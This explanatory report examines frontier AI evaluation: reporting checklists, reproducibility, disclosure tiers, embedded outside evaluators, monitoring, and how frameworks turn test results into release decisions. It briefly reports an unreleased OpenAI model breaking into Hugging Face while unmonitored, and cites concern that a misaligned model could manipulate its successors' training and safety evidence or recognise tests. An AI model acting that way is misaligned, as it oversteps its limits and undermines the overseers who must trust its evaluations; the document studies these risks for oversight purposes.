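STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist for reporting benchmark results on chemical and biological weapons risks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The criteria cover the threat the test relates to, the test's questions and grading, elicitation, the results, comparisons with human performance, and how the developer interpreted the results. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a poor test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

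In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the researchers graded the reporting separately. All three then settled any disagreements and invited the companies to object.

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, in part or in full, by at least one report, but each report on its own met far fewer. OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. No report gave a sample question, fully described elicitation or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

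Two of the gaps would have changed how readers saw the results. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one right answer per question, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires a model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but not that an easier format might hide an improvement.

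Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini outscored them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. That makes the results look much more serious, although the experts took a harder version of the virology test, so the comparison on that test favors Gemini.

All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, the checklist they used to grade companies. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so typical reports in early 2025 were probably worse.

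Reports also include little about the circumstances of testing. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside testers, giving 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated and 1.15 for how they did it, but only 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Without knowing a tester's access and budget, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing.

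### How many results outsiders could rerun

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies, each on one flagship model. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and companies could dispute their scores. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

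The index counts a test as reproducible only if the company has published the code and prompts. Its results for three kinds of test show that companies rarely publish both.

| Kind of test | Companies publishing results | Companies publishing code and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Risks | 4 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| How well safeguards work | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

Only IBM and AI21 Labs published the code and prompts for their capability tests, and neither company competes with OpenAI or Anthropic at the frontier. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

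Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the difference between the first two rows. Good capability results help sell a product, whereas publishing risks could encourage lawsuits from people the model harms.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked at individual scores instead of companies. Their database combines about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, drawn from leaderboards, standard testing software and contributions by other researchers. They checked whether each record included the most basic settings needed to rerun the test: the temperature and maximum number of tokens and, for tests of agents, the harness, plan and limits. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For tests of agents, the plan and limits were always missing.

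The database also has 180 cases in which both a developer and an outsider reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. The zero may partly reflect how the database was built, because a setting mentioned deep in a developer's PDF could be missing from the record. Still, someone comparing models would have the same trouble finding it. Even a complete record would not guarantee a successful rerun, since the check ignores hardware and several other details.

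Outside checks are rare even where they are possible. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Reuel and colleagues applied the 5% threshold to every benchmark without allowing for chance, so some disagreements on small benchmarks may be noise.

Outsiders cannot reproduce some of the results published for even the best-documented frontier models. Simula found that several of the strongest results in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depended on internal test software, proprietary methods, very large budgets or settings unavailable to customers. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either about contamination and comparisons with competitors. But Anthropic had stopped publishing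 some details about contaminated training data.

### Whether companies are disclosing less

The average score on the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The researchers had also changed the test, so the drop doesn't by itself show that companies became much more secretive. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and several became stricter. For instance, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, and now has to list the ones it deliberately trained for.

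The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This lowers scores even if a company's public documents stay the same, because companies used to disclose new information in those reports. For companies that didn't submit one, the researchers had to search for information themselves and could miss things. When they had an AI agent do the same search for six companies, it found extra information on an average of 13 questions per company but missed information that people had found on eight.

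Some of the decline was real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation and energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not. The index is good evidence that disclosure was poor in 2025, but much weaker evidence of how much it had declined since 2024.

### The argument that the weightiest claims have the weakest support

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that AI safety has an "evidential inversion". In most machine learning research, they say, people expect more openness when a result matters more. Companies and governments act on claims that a frontier model is below a dangerous threshold or that its safeguards are adequate, yet developers often withhold the prompts, grading rules and test software behind those claims. Scientists find measurement errors by reproducing results, so these claims are the most likely to contain undetected errors. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore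 treat missing materials as a weakness in the evidence, whatever the reason for withholding them.

They judge reproducibility to be high for traditional image-recognition tests, moderate for benchmarks like MMLU, low for safety benchmarks, and close to zero for overall conclusions about risk. The index partly supports these judgements, since far fewer companies publish any results on risks and safeguards than on capabilities. But of the four companies that published risk results, one made its tests reproducible, compared with two of the twelve that published capability results. These numbers are tiny, but the main difference between risk and capability testing seems to be whether companies publish results at all.

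The bottom of the scale is less convincing, because an overall conclusion about risk is partly a judgement, which nobody can rerun. The argument is strongest where a conclusion depends on a particular test that outsiders cannot check.

### Three levels of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to require authors to list every safety claim they make about a frontier model. For each claim, authors would state the model version tested, the test conditions and the uncertainty, and choose one of three tiers.

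| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release creates no serious risk | Prompts, code, grading rules and model version | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Confidential | Release is risky, but trusted reviewers can see the material | Everything to the reviewers, and a summary to the public | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
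| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, with no conclusion that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

A single paper could draw on public tests, private tests and incident records. For example, a hypothetical developer might publish its results on a public set of harmful requests, show a panel its 2,400 private prompts about weapons, and mention only as context that incidents did not worsen over 90 days.

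The panel would have five to seven members from universities and government AI institutes. They would serve three-year terms and step aside if they had worked with the developer in the past five years. The panel would publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate and start with no more than five papers per conference.

The restricted tier is the most useful part of the proposal because it would let a developer keep its secrets but not use secret evidence to support a strong public conclusion. The main limitation is that NeurIPS reviews research papers, while companies usually justify releases in system cards, which no conference reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the credibility of peer review. That may be true for some of their research, but a company can launch a model without peer review.

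### Applying the tiers to a system card

The tiers could still help people read a system card. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low rather than very low". It said it was less certain because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, and referred to its August 2026 risk report.

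Developers could publish much of the support for such a claim, including what "low" and "very low" mean, what happened in the incidents, and the scores on behavioural tests with their error bars. They could show reviewers transcripts from internal use and test scenarios that future models might learn to recognise if published. Some material, such as customers' private data, might have to stay restricted.

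Readers can learn from the card why the rating changed, and the change is more believable because it makes the company look worse, but they can't work out whether "low" is correct. The rating would count as strong support for a release only if qualified outsiders examined the confidential evidence and published their opinion of it. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic's policy already promises external reviewers a private version of its risk reports. That would meet the standard for the confidential tier if the reviewers had everything relevant and published a conclusion on this claim.

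Under the proposal, if the decisive evidence were restricted, Anthropic could still report it as context. For example, it could say that it knew of no serious incident during a given period of internal use, but it could not present that as proof that the risk was low enough for release.

### Good reasons for withholding evidence

Some evidence is dangerous to publish. A test that accurately measures whether a model could help build a biological weapon contains a list of problems that a weapon builder has to solve, and the answer key gives the solutions. Even a summary of the results might show an attacker which stage of the work the model is best at. Nobody can take the information back after publication, so a developer has good reason to be cautious even when the chance of misuse is small.

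Confidential review answers most of this objection. Under STREAM's similar solution, the developer omits the dangerous details, gives them to an independent body such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in its report. But sharing the material with more people makes leaks more likely. For the most dangerous tests, that risk may be a reason to accept the restricted tier and the weaker claim that comes with it.

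Developers also keep tests secret so that models cannot learn the answers or recognise the scenarios. Confidential review works well here too, because reviewers can examine the questions without putting them online. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one sample question, which would give other readers some idea of the difficulty while exposing very little of the test.

Trade secrets are a harder case. A company may have spent heavily on a harness that draws out a model's best performance, and competitors could copy it for free if it were published. A rule requiring full publication could therefore discourage good testing, since the companies that test most thoroughly would have to disclose the most. Information about training data can also expose a company to copyright claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose letting a single qualified reviewer examine proprietary material that is not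 dangerous, which should keep it from competitors.

Even if the evidence stays private, a voluntary review carries legal and commercial risk, because customers and lawyers will read the reviewer's public conclusion if it finds the evidence inadequate. A company that expects such a result can avoid the review, which is an argument for the legal duties to publish that some governments have introduced.

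Companies also vary widely in what they consider too sensitive to publish. Anthropic and Google have both withheld some information, citing security, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn a point on the transparency index. A developer that withholds evidence should therefore explain what harm it is trying to prevent and why confidential review would not be enough.

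## Evaluators from outside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors or competitors, so the company will show that information to outside evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. Readers then have to trust the evaluators, so it matters who they are and what the company lets them do.

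An external evaluator is an organisation, other than the developer, that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence. An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator whose staff work at the developer, with access close to an employee's. An evaluator is independent to the extent that the developer cannot influence what the evaluator examines, concludes or publishes.

Embedded evaluators are external by definition, but they may not be independent. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is placing researchers inside OpenAI. OpenAI says their findings are mainly for its own staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A university group that tests a public chatbot can be fully independent without working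 inside the company. An internal audit team can also have some independence if it reports to the board and managers cannot dismiss its members.

### Who controls the evaluation

An evaluator's independence is hard to judge as a whole, but readers can check who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who sets the scope of the evaluation, who controls publication and who can end the arrangement.

At present the developer usually chooses its outside evaluators. This matters even if every evaluator is honest, because a company can pick one whose methods or past conclusions suit it. OpenAI also approves the individual staff that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sends to its offices. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible reasons for screening, but they still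 let OpenAI reject people who would be assessing it.

Payment is the easiest part of an evaluator's independence to check. METR relies on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large numbers of free tokens from the companies. Transluce is also working at OpenAI without a fee, while OpenAI pays for the computing.

Control over an evaluation's scope can matter more than money, because an evaluator that is free to publish its findings still can't report on questions it couldn't investigate. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

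A developer can control the publication of an outside review by redacting, delaying or vetoing it. A redaction leaves a visible gap, and a delayed review may appear after the release it was about. With a veto, the public may never learn that a review took place. Anthropic had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR about the company's August report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but a harsher review under the same terms might not have appeared.

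Finally, a developer that can end the arrangement at will can influence every other part of it, because the evaluator may want to work with the developer again. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### What each kind of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., January 2026) proposes a common way to describe evaluators' access. It distinguishes access to the model, information about the model, and time allowed for testing, and defines three levels. At AL1, evaluators can send the model inputs and read its outputs, and receive minimal information. AL2 gives them a partial view inside the model and substantial information, and AL3 gives them full access to the model and comprehensive information.

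The kinds of access in current agreements support different conclusions.

| Access | What an evaluator can judge | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | What users can get from the product | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do when it tries | Whether it tried |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model wrote about being tested or underperforming | Anything it did not write down |
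| Internal documents and staff | Whether the company's own argument holds, and how it uses and monitors its models | Whatever the company did not record or show |

For example, the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request on SecureBio's DNA-ordering benchmark, which hid the ability that the version without biological safeguards showed.

An evaluator with access to a company's documents and staff can question its reasoning as well as its scores. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public product could not have made that argument, because much of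 the evidence about automated research is inside Anthropic.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two further reasons for looking beyond the finished model. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where a model runs. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, which helps evaluators start sooner but gives them little insight into procedures. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI, they found weaknesses in its system for monitoring internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones affecting the live system, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

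*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) extends this from testing models to auditing companies. In these audits, outsiders use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The paper's AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. More access does not guarantee more assurance, because an evaluator who sees hundreds of internal documents may still be easy to mislead if the company selected them all.

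### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which set out five conditions for such evaluations to be credible.

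Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares both arrangements with the Forum's conditions.

| Forum's condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| No ownership by the developer, other significant business with it, or payment that depends on findings | No payment; one team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it | No payment to Transluce; OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |
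| Several organisations with different expertise | Only METR has employee-like access; other evaluators have less | Four organisations with separate assignments |
| Publication subject only to quick, limited redactions | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can seek redactions and delays; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Protection against retaliation | METR says that criticism could cost it access | Transluce can take disputes to a board committee |
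| Access equal to that of highly privileged staff | Nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team | Limited to an agreed scope |

Anthropic comes closer to the Forum's standard on access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff can use internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors and that Anthropic has no veto over publication. Under Anthropic's other arrangements, SecureBio and Accenture have narrower access and more limited rights to publish. Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group in December 2025 to sell Claude to large companies, which is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition on other business.

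OpenAI's pilot is broader but more restrictive. Transluce has six weeks and will see selected evaluations, and it describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised, and Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators. Some of the access is deep within the pilot's narrow scope. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including saved versions of the model and monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within that run.

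The most damaging of OpenAI's terms is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, because the dangers of internal use are a large part of the reason to embed evaluators. The public will not see Transluce's complete findings, but Transluce will give them to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is above the company's management.

Apollo Research, which has six people at OpenAI for four months, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from one misinformed employee's mistakes. It also means an employee who contradicts the company's account cannot be the only source for a published finding.

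Both companies let evaluators disclose how the terms limited their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Transluce plans to list every request it makes for further access, OpenAI's answer, and the effect on Transluce's conclusions. Such a list places little burden on the company. Without one, readers could not tell whether an evaluator found no problem or never had the chance to look.

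### When the evidence stays inside

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a common objection in its title. Even if an evaluator sees everything, the public gets a conclusion that is only as good as the evidence and methods behind it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good test of the objection. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could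 help other developers move faster.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR published a benchmark-based estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe. The public can therefore see that the conclusion depends heavily on judgement, but cannot check whether the hidden evidence justifies that judgement.

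In November, a committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not prevent Anthropic from sharing it confidentially. He asked for it by 11 December. His argument is strong, because Anthropic's stated worry is that competitors will learn from the evidence, and a parliamentary committee is not a competitor. Sharing the report would still increase the chance of a leak, but a second qualified reader could say whether METR's conclusion follows from the evidence METR saw.

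Full publication would solve only part of the problem, because the evaluation methods are also immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. Companies rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough for anyone to prove false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment benchmarks simply because its training taught it to. Cotra was writing in a personal capacity, but she works at METR, an outside evaluator, so her criticism does not come from a dislike of outside evaluation.

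### Whether companies act on the findings

A sound evaluation can also change nothing. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, is the largest attempt so far to find out how often this happens. The researchers collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. They kept 211 that described a problem in an identifiable model or company and might count as a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

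They then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action.

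These figures do not show that companies ignored 86% of the problems. A company may fix a flaw without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting whoever found the flaw. OpenAI's change to GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's early tests, for example, would count under the study's definition only if OpenAI had documented it and credited SecureBio. The researchers also had to judge which risks were significant and which responses were proportionate, and other people might judge these differently.

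But the result would be reassuring only if quiet fixes were very common. If companies had secretly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 significant risks, or 43% of the total, would still have had no response. A fix that outsiders cannot connect to a problem is also of limited use for accountability, because the evaluator does not know whether to test again.

Outside review can also change what a company writes. In May 2026 METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It wrote the second expecting Anthropic to revise the report, and included an appendix on how the versions differed. Better reasoning in a risk report is useful, but it is not the kind of mitigation the Belfer researchers were looking for.

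### Dependence without payment

METR refuses company money, but Gyges (2026) still does not consider it a meaningful check on Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* gives three reasons: METR is too close to Anthropic socially, it has too few staff, and it has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw.

The first premise relies on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that a financial auditor who has lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have a conflict of interest. Disclosing such ties is better than hiding them, but accountants in that position have to step aside. METR did take one precaution in its study of Anthropic, by having a colleague without the conflict review the work of the team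 member who had been offered a job.

The concern about staffing is also reasonable. The Anthropic study took about 28 weeks of one person's full-time work, which is enough to examine one question carefully but not to supervise a company. METR lists fewer than 30 technical staff besides its leadership and has now taken on work at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The premise about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors act for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them, whereas METR needs the company's permission to be there. METR's work still has some value, because it can report publicly that a company has denied it access. Its published disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold is also some evidence that it will say unwelcome things. But METR cannot make Anthropic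 change course, and it has been modest about its role. In an older forum post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

### Who is qualified to evaluate

AI evaluators don't need a licence or an examination, and each company applies its own criteria when choosing them. Anthropic looks for expertise in testing frontier models, including knowledge of how such tests go wrong. A company can therefore hire a weak evaluator, and readers can't easily compare a report from METR with one from a large consultancy. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

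The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard called AEF-1 for the conditions under which evaluators work, and Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI. Documenting terms this way makes agreements easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether an evaluator is competent. Formal qualifications would help with that. However, if Cotra is right that the methods are unsettled, an exam written now could favour organisations that are good at today's benchmarks and exclude people with better ideas.

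### A clearinghouse to assign and pay evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators against minimum standards, decide which evaluator audits which developer, and fund the evaluators from fees paid by companies that opt in. Because developers would no longer choose or directly pay their evaluators, an evaluator would have less reason to worry about losing future work over a harsh report.

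The proposal compares this with crash tests, aircraft certification, drug approval and financial audits, in which auditors accredited by an independent board under government oversight check public companies' books. The clearinghouse would be stricter than financial auditing in one respect, because American companies generally still choose and pay their own auditors. But AI evaluators have much less guidance than auditors, who check books against detailed accounting rules. No comparable rules yet define an acceptable argument that a frontier model is safe.

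A neutral body that assigns evaluators also needs enough qualified ones to choose from. If only two organisations can competently assess a model's ability to automate research, the body has little choice, and sending a less qualified one for the sake of fairness would make the evaluation worse. The proposal's funding for new evaluators should help, but training them will take years.

The opt-in fee is a weakness, since a company that expects bad findings can stay out. Requiring companies to commit for several years at a time would help, because they would have to decide before knowing how future models would perform. Government involvement also has risks. The authors worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, yet their clearinghouse would oversee evaluators under direct government supervision. Congress would have to protect it from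 that influence.

Even a well-run clearinghouse would determine only who chooses the evaluator and who pays it. Anthropic paid METR nothing and still dropped part of the study and redacted most of the key evidence. An assigned evaluator would do better only if the rules also guaranteed its access, limited redactions and stopped the developer from ending the work early.

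## How test results become a decision to release

The developer decides who can use a model and when, whatever outside evaluators find. It usually makes this decision several times for the same model, first giving access to its own staff and sometimes eventually releasing the weights for anyone to download.

### Five forms of release

| Form | Who could be harmed | What the developer can still learn | What it can undo |
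|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, and anyone the model can reach online | How the model behaves in long, real work | Nearly all access, if someone notices a problem |
| Selected partners | Partners, and people their staff could target | What skilled users can do with it | Access, one partner at a time |
| Paid interface | Customers, and people their products affect | Patterns of misuse | Access, and weak safeguards |
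| General public | Anyone, including children and people in crisis | Rare problems that appear only among millions of users | The same, after many more people have used it |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone, including victims of altered copies | Whatever users and researchers choose to report | Nothing, for copies people already have |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. While a model runs only on the developer's machines, the developer can quickly add a safeguard or cut off a user. It can't do either to a downloaded copy, and taking the file off its website doesn't delete existing copies. Users can also alter their copies, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that publishing the weights may let people remove safeguards trained into the model. A developer therefore has to test what the model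 could do after others modify it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests giving the model extra training during dangerous-capability tests if the company plans to publish the weights.

Publishing a model's weights makes its evaluations much easier to reproduce, because other teams can keep testing the same model even if the developer withdraws it.

Cutting off access also has limits. A customer who has used a hosted model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw after the developer closes the account.

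### Harm before launch

During a test in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A safety review just before launch would have come too late to prevent the breach.

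OpenAI has since introduced classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. They increase the computing needed by about 20%. In November it published further rules for research, internal use and external release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection, and that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. Even so, if an alert can still take half an hour, most of the damage could happen before anyone gives the order.

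Wrongly approving a model for internal use could also make the tests for the next public release unreliable. Anthropic worries in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that a misaligned model used widely inside an AI company could manipulate its successors' training and the evidence used to judge their safety.

### From a danger to a decision

Safety frameworks try to settle as much as possible before a model exists. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that METR does not present as an ideal policy, has a clear example about hacking. The reasoning goes like this:

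1. **Danger:** a model could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself.
2. **Threshold:** it can do so at no greater cost than hiring human experts.
3. **Test:** with good elicitation, it solves half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours.
4. **Required safeguards:** the developer protects the weights from most thieves before building such a model, and checks the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities before releasing it.
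5. **Remaining risk:** the developer works out what could still go wrong with those safeguards in place.
6. **Judgement:** someone decides whether that risk is acceptable.

A company can write down the danger, threshold, test and safeguards years in advance, but not the remaining risk, which depends on how well the safeguards work on the actual model. The eight-hour figure is only a stand-in for real attacks.

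According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all twelve companies with published policies called for safeguards on release, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

### What the three frameworks require

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | A regular report every three to six months, and an extra analysis for a significantly more capable public model | Any new frontier model for release, a major change such as publishing weights, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain | The first external release of a frontier model, and later versions if their new abilities could undermine the earlier reasoning |
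| Models used only internally | Analysis within 30 days of finding that one poses significantly greater risks | Tests for agents that substantially extend the frontier | Periodic risk assessments once a model might be able to evade basic oversight |
| What a crossed threshold requires | Mostly a published account of the risks and protections, and of whether the benefits justify the risks | At High, adequate safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | A safety case and internal approval before external release, and before high-risk internal use if the model could speed up AI research |

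OpenAI's duty at the Critical level is the strictest on paper. The company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. It paused work on the model, and on 18 August it said it was rewriting the framework. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The new protections included stricter isolation and encryption of saved versions of the model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

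The rule had some effect, since OpenAI stopped work and strengthened its protections. But the 2025 text never defined the Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and it announced the rewrite eleven days after it could no longer rule out that one had. It was therefore deciding how much protection was enough while a valuable model was on hold. Companies set thresholds in advance to avoid this situation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, had already criticised the framework for not specifying how confident the company must be that its safeguards work.

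Anthropic's policy has become less binding. The first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed it not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Since February 2026 the company has instead recommended that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and it says it cannot promise to follow that recommendation alone. It does promise not to weaken its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also makes some commitments to delay, which depend on what competitors do.

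Google's framework includes an alert threshold, which flags when a model may soon reach a critical level. If a model crosses this threshold but Google judges that the critical level is still distant, Google may move the threshold. That is sensible when the original threshold was too cautious. But Google can move it after seeing the score, so the company should publish the old threshold, the new one and its reasons for the change.

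### Rules, safety cases and judgement

A rule fixes the consequence of a test result in advance, for example "no public release if the model succeeds in three of 30 attempts". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a particular use is acceptable. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Unaided judgement means that someone in authority weighs what they know and decides, without having to satisfy a rule or set out an argument.

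OpenAI's framework lists claims that could form a safety case against misuse: the model refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it, monitors catch the requests it fails to refuse, and only trusted people have access. Suppose that, tested separately, refusals stop 95% of harmful requests and monitors catch 90%. About five of every 1,000 harmful requests succeed if the two safeguards work independently, but about 50 succeed if every trick that gets past the refusals also gets past the monitors. A developer could report both rates accurately and still underestimate the risk by a factor of ten, so a good safety case needs evidence that the safeguards don't fail together.

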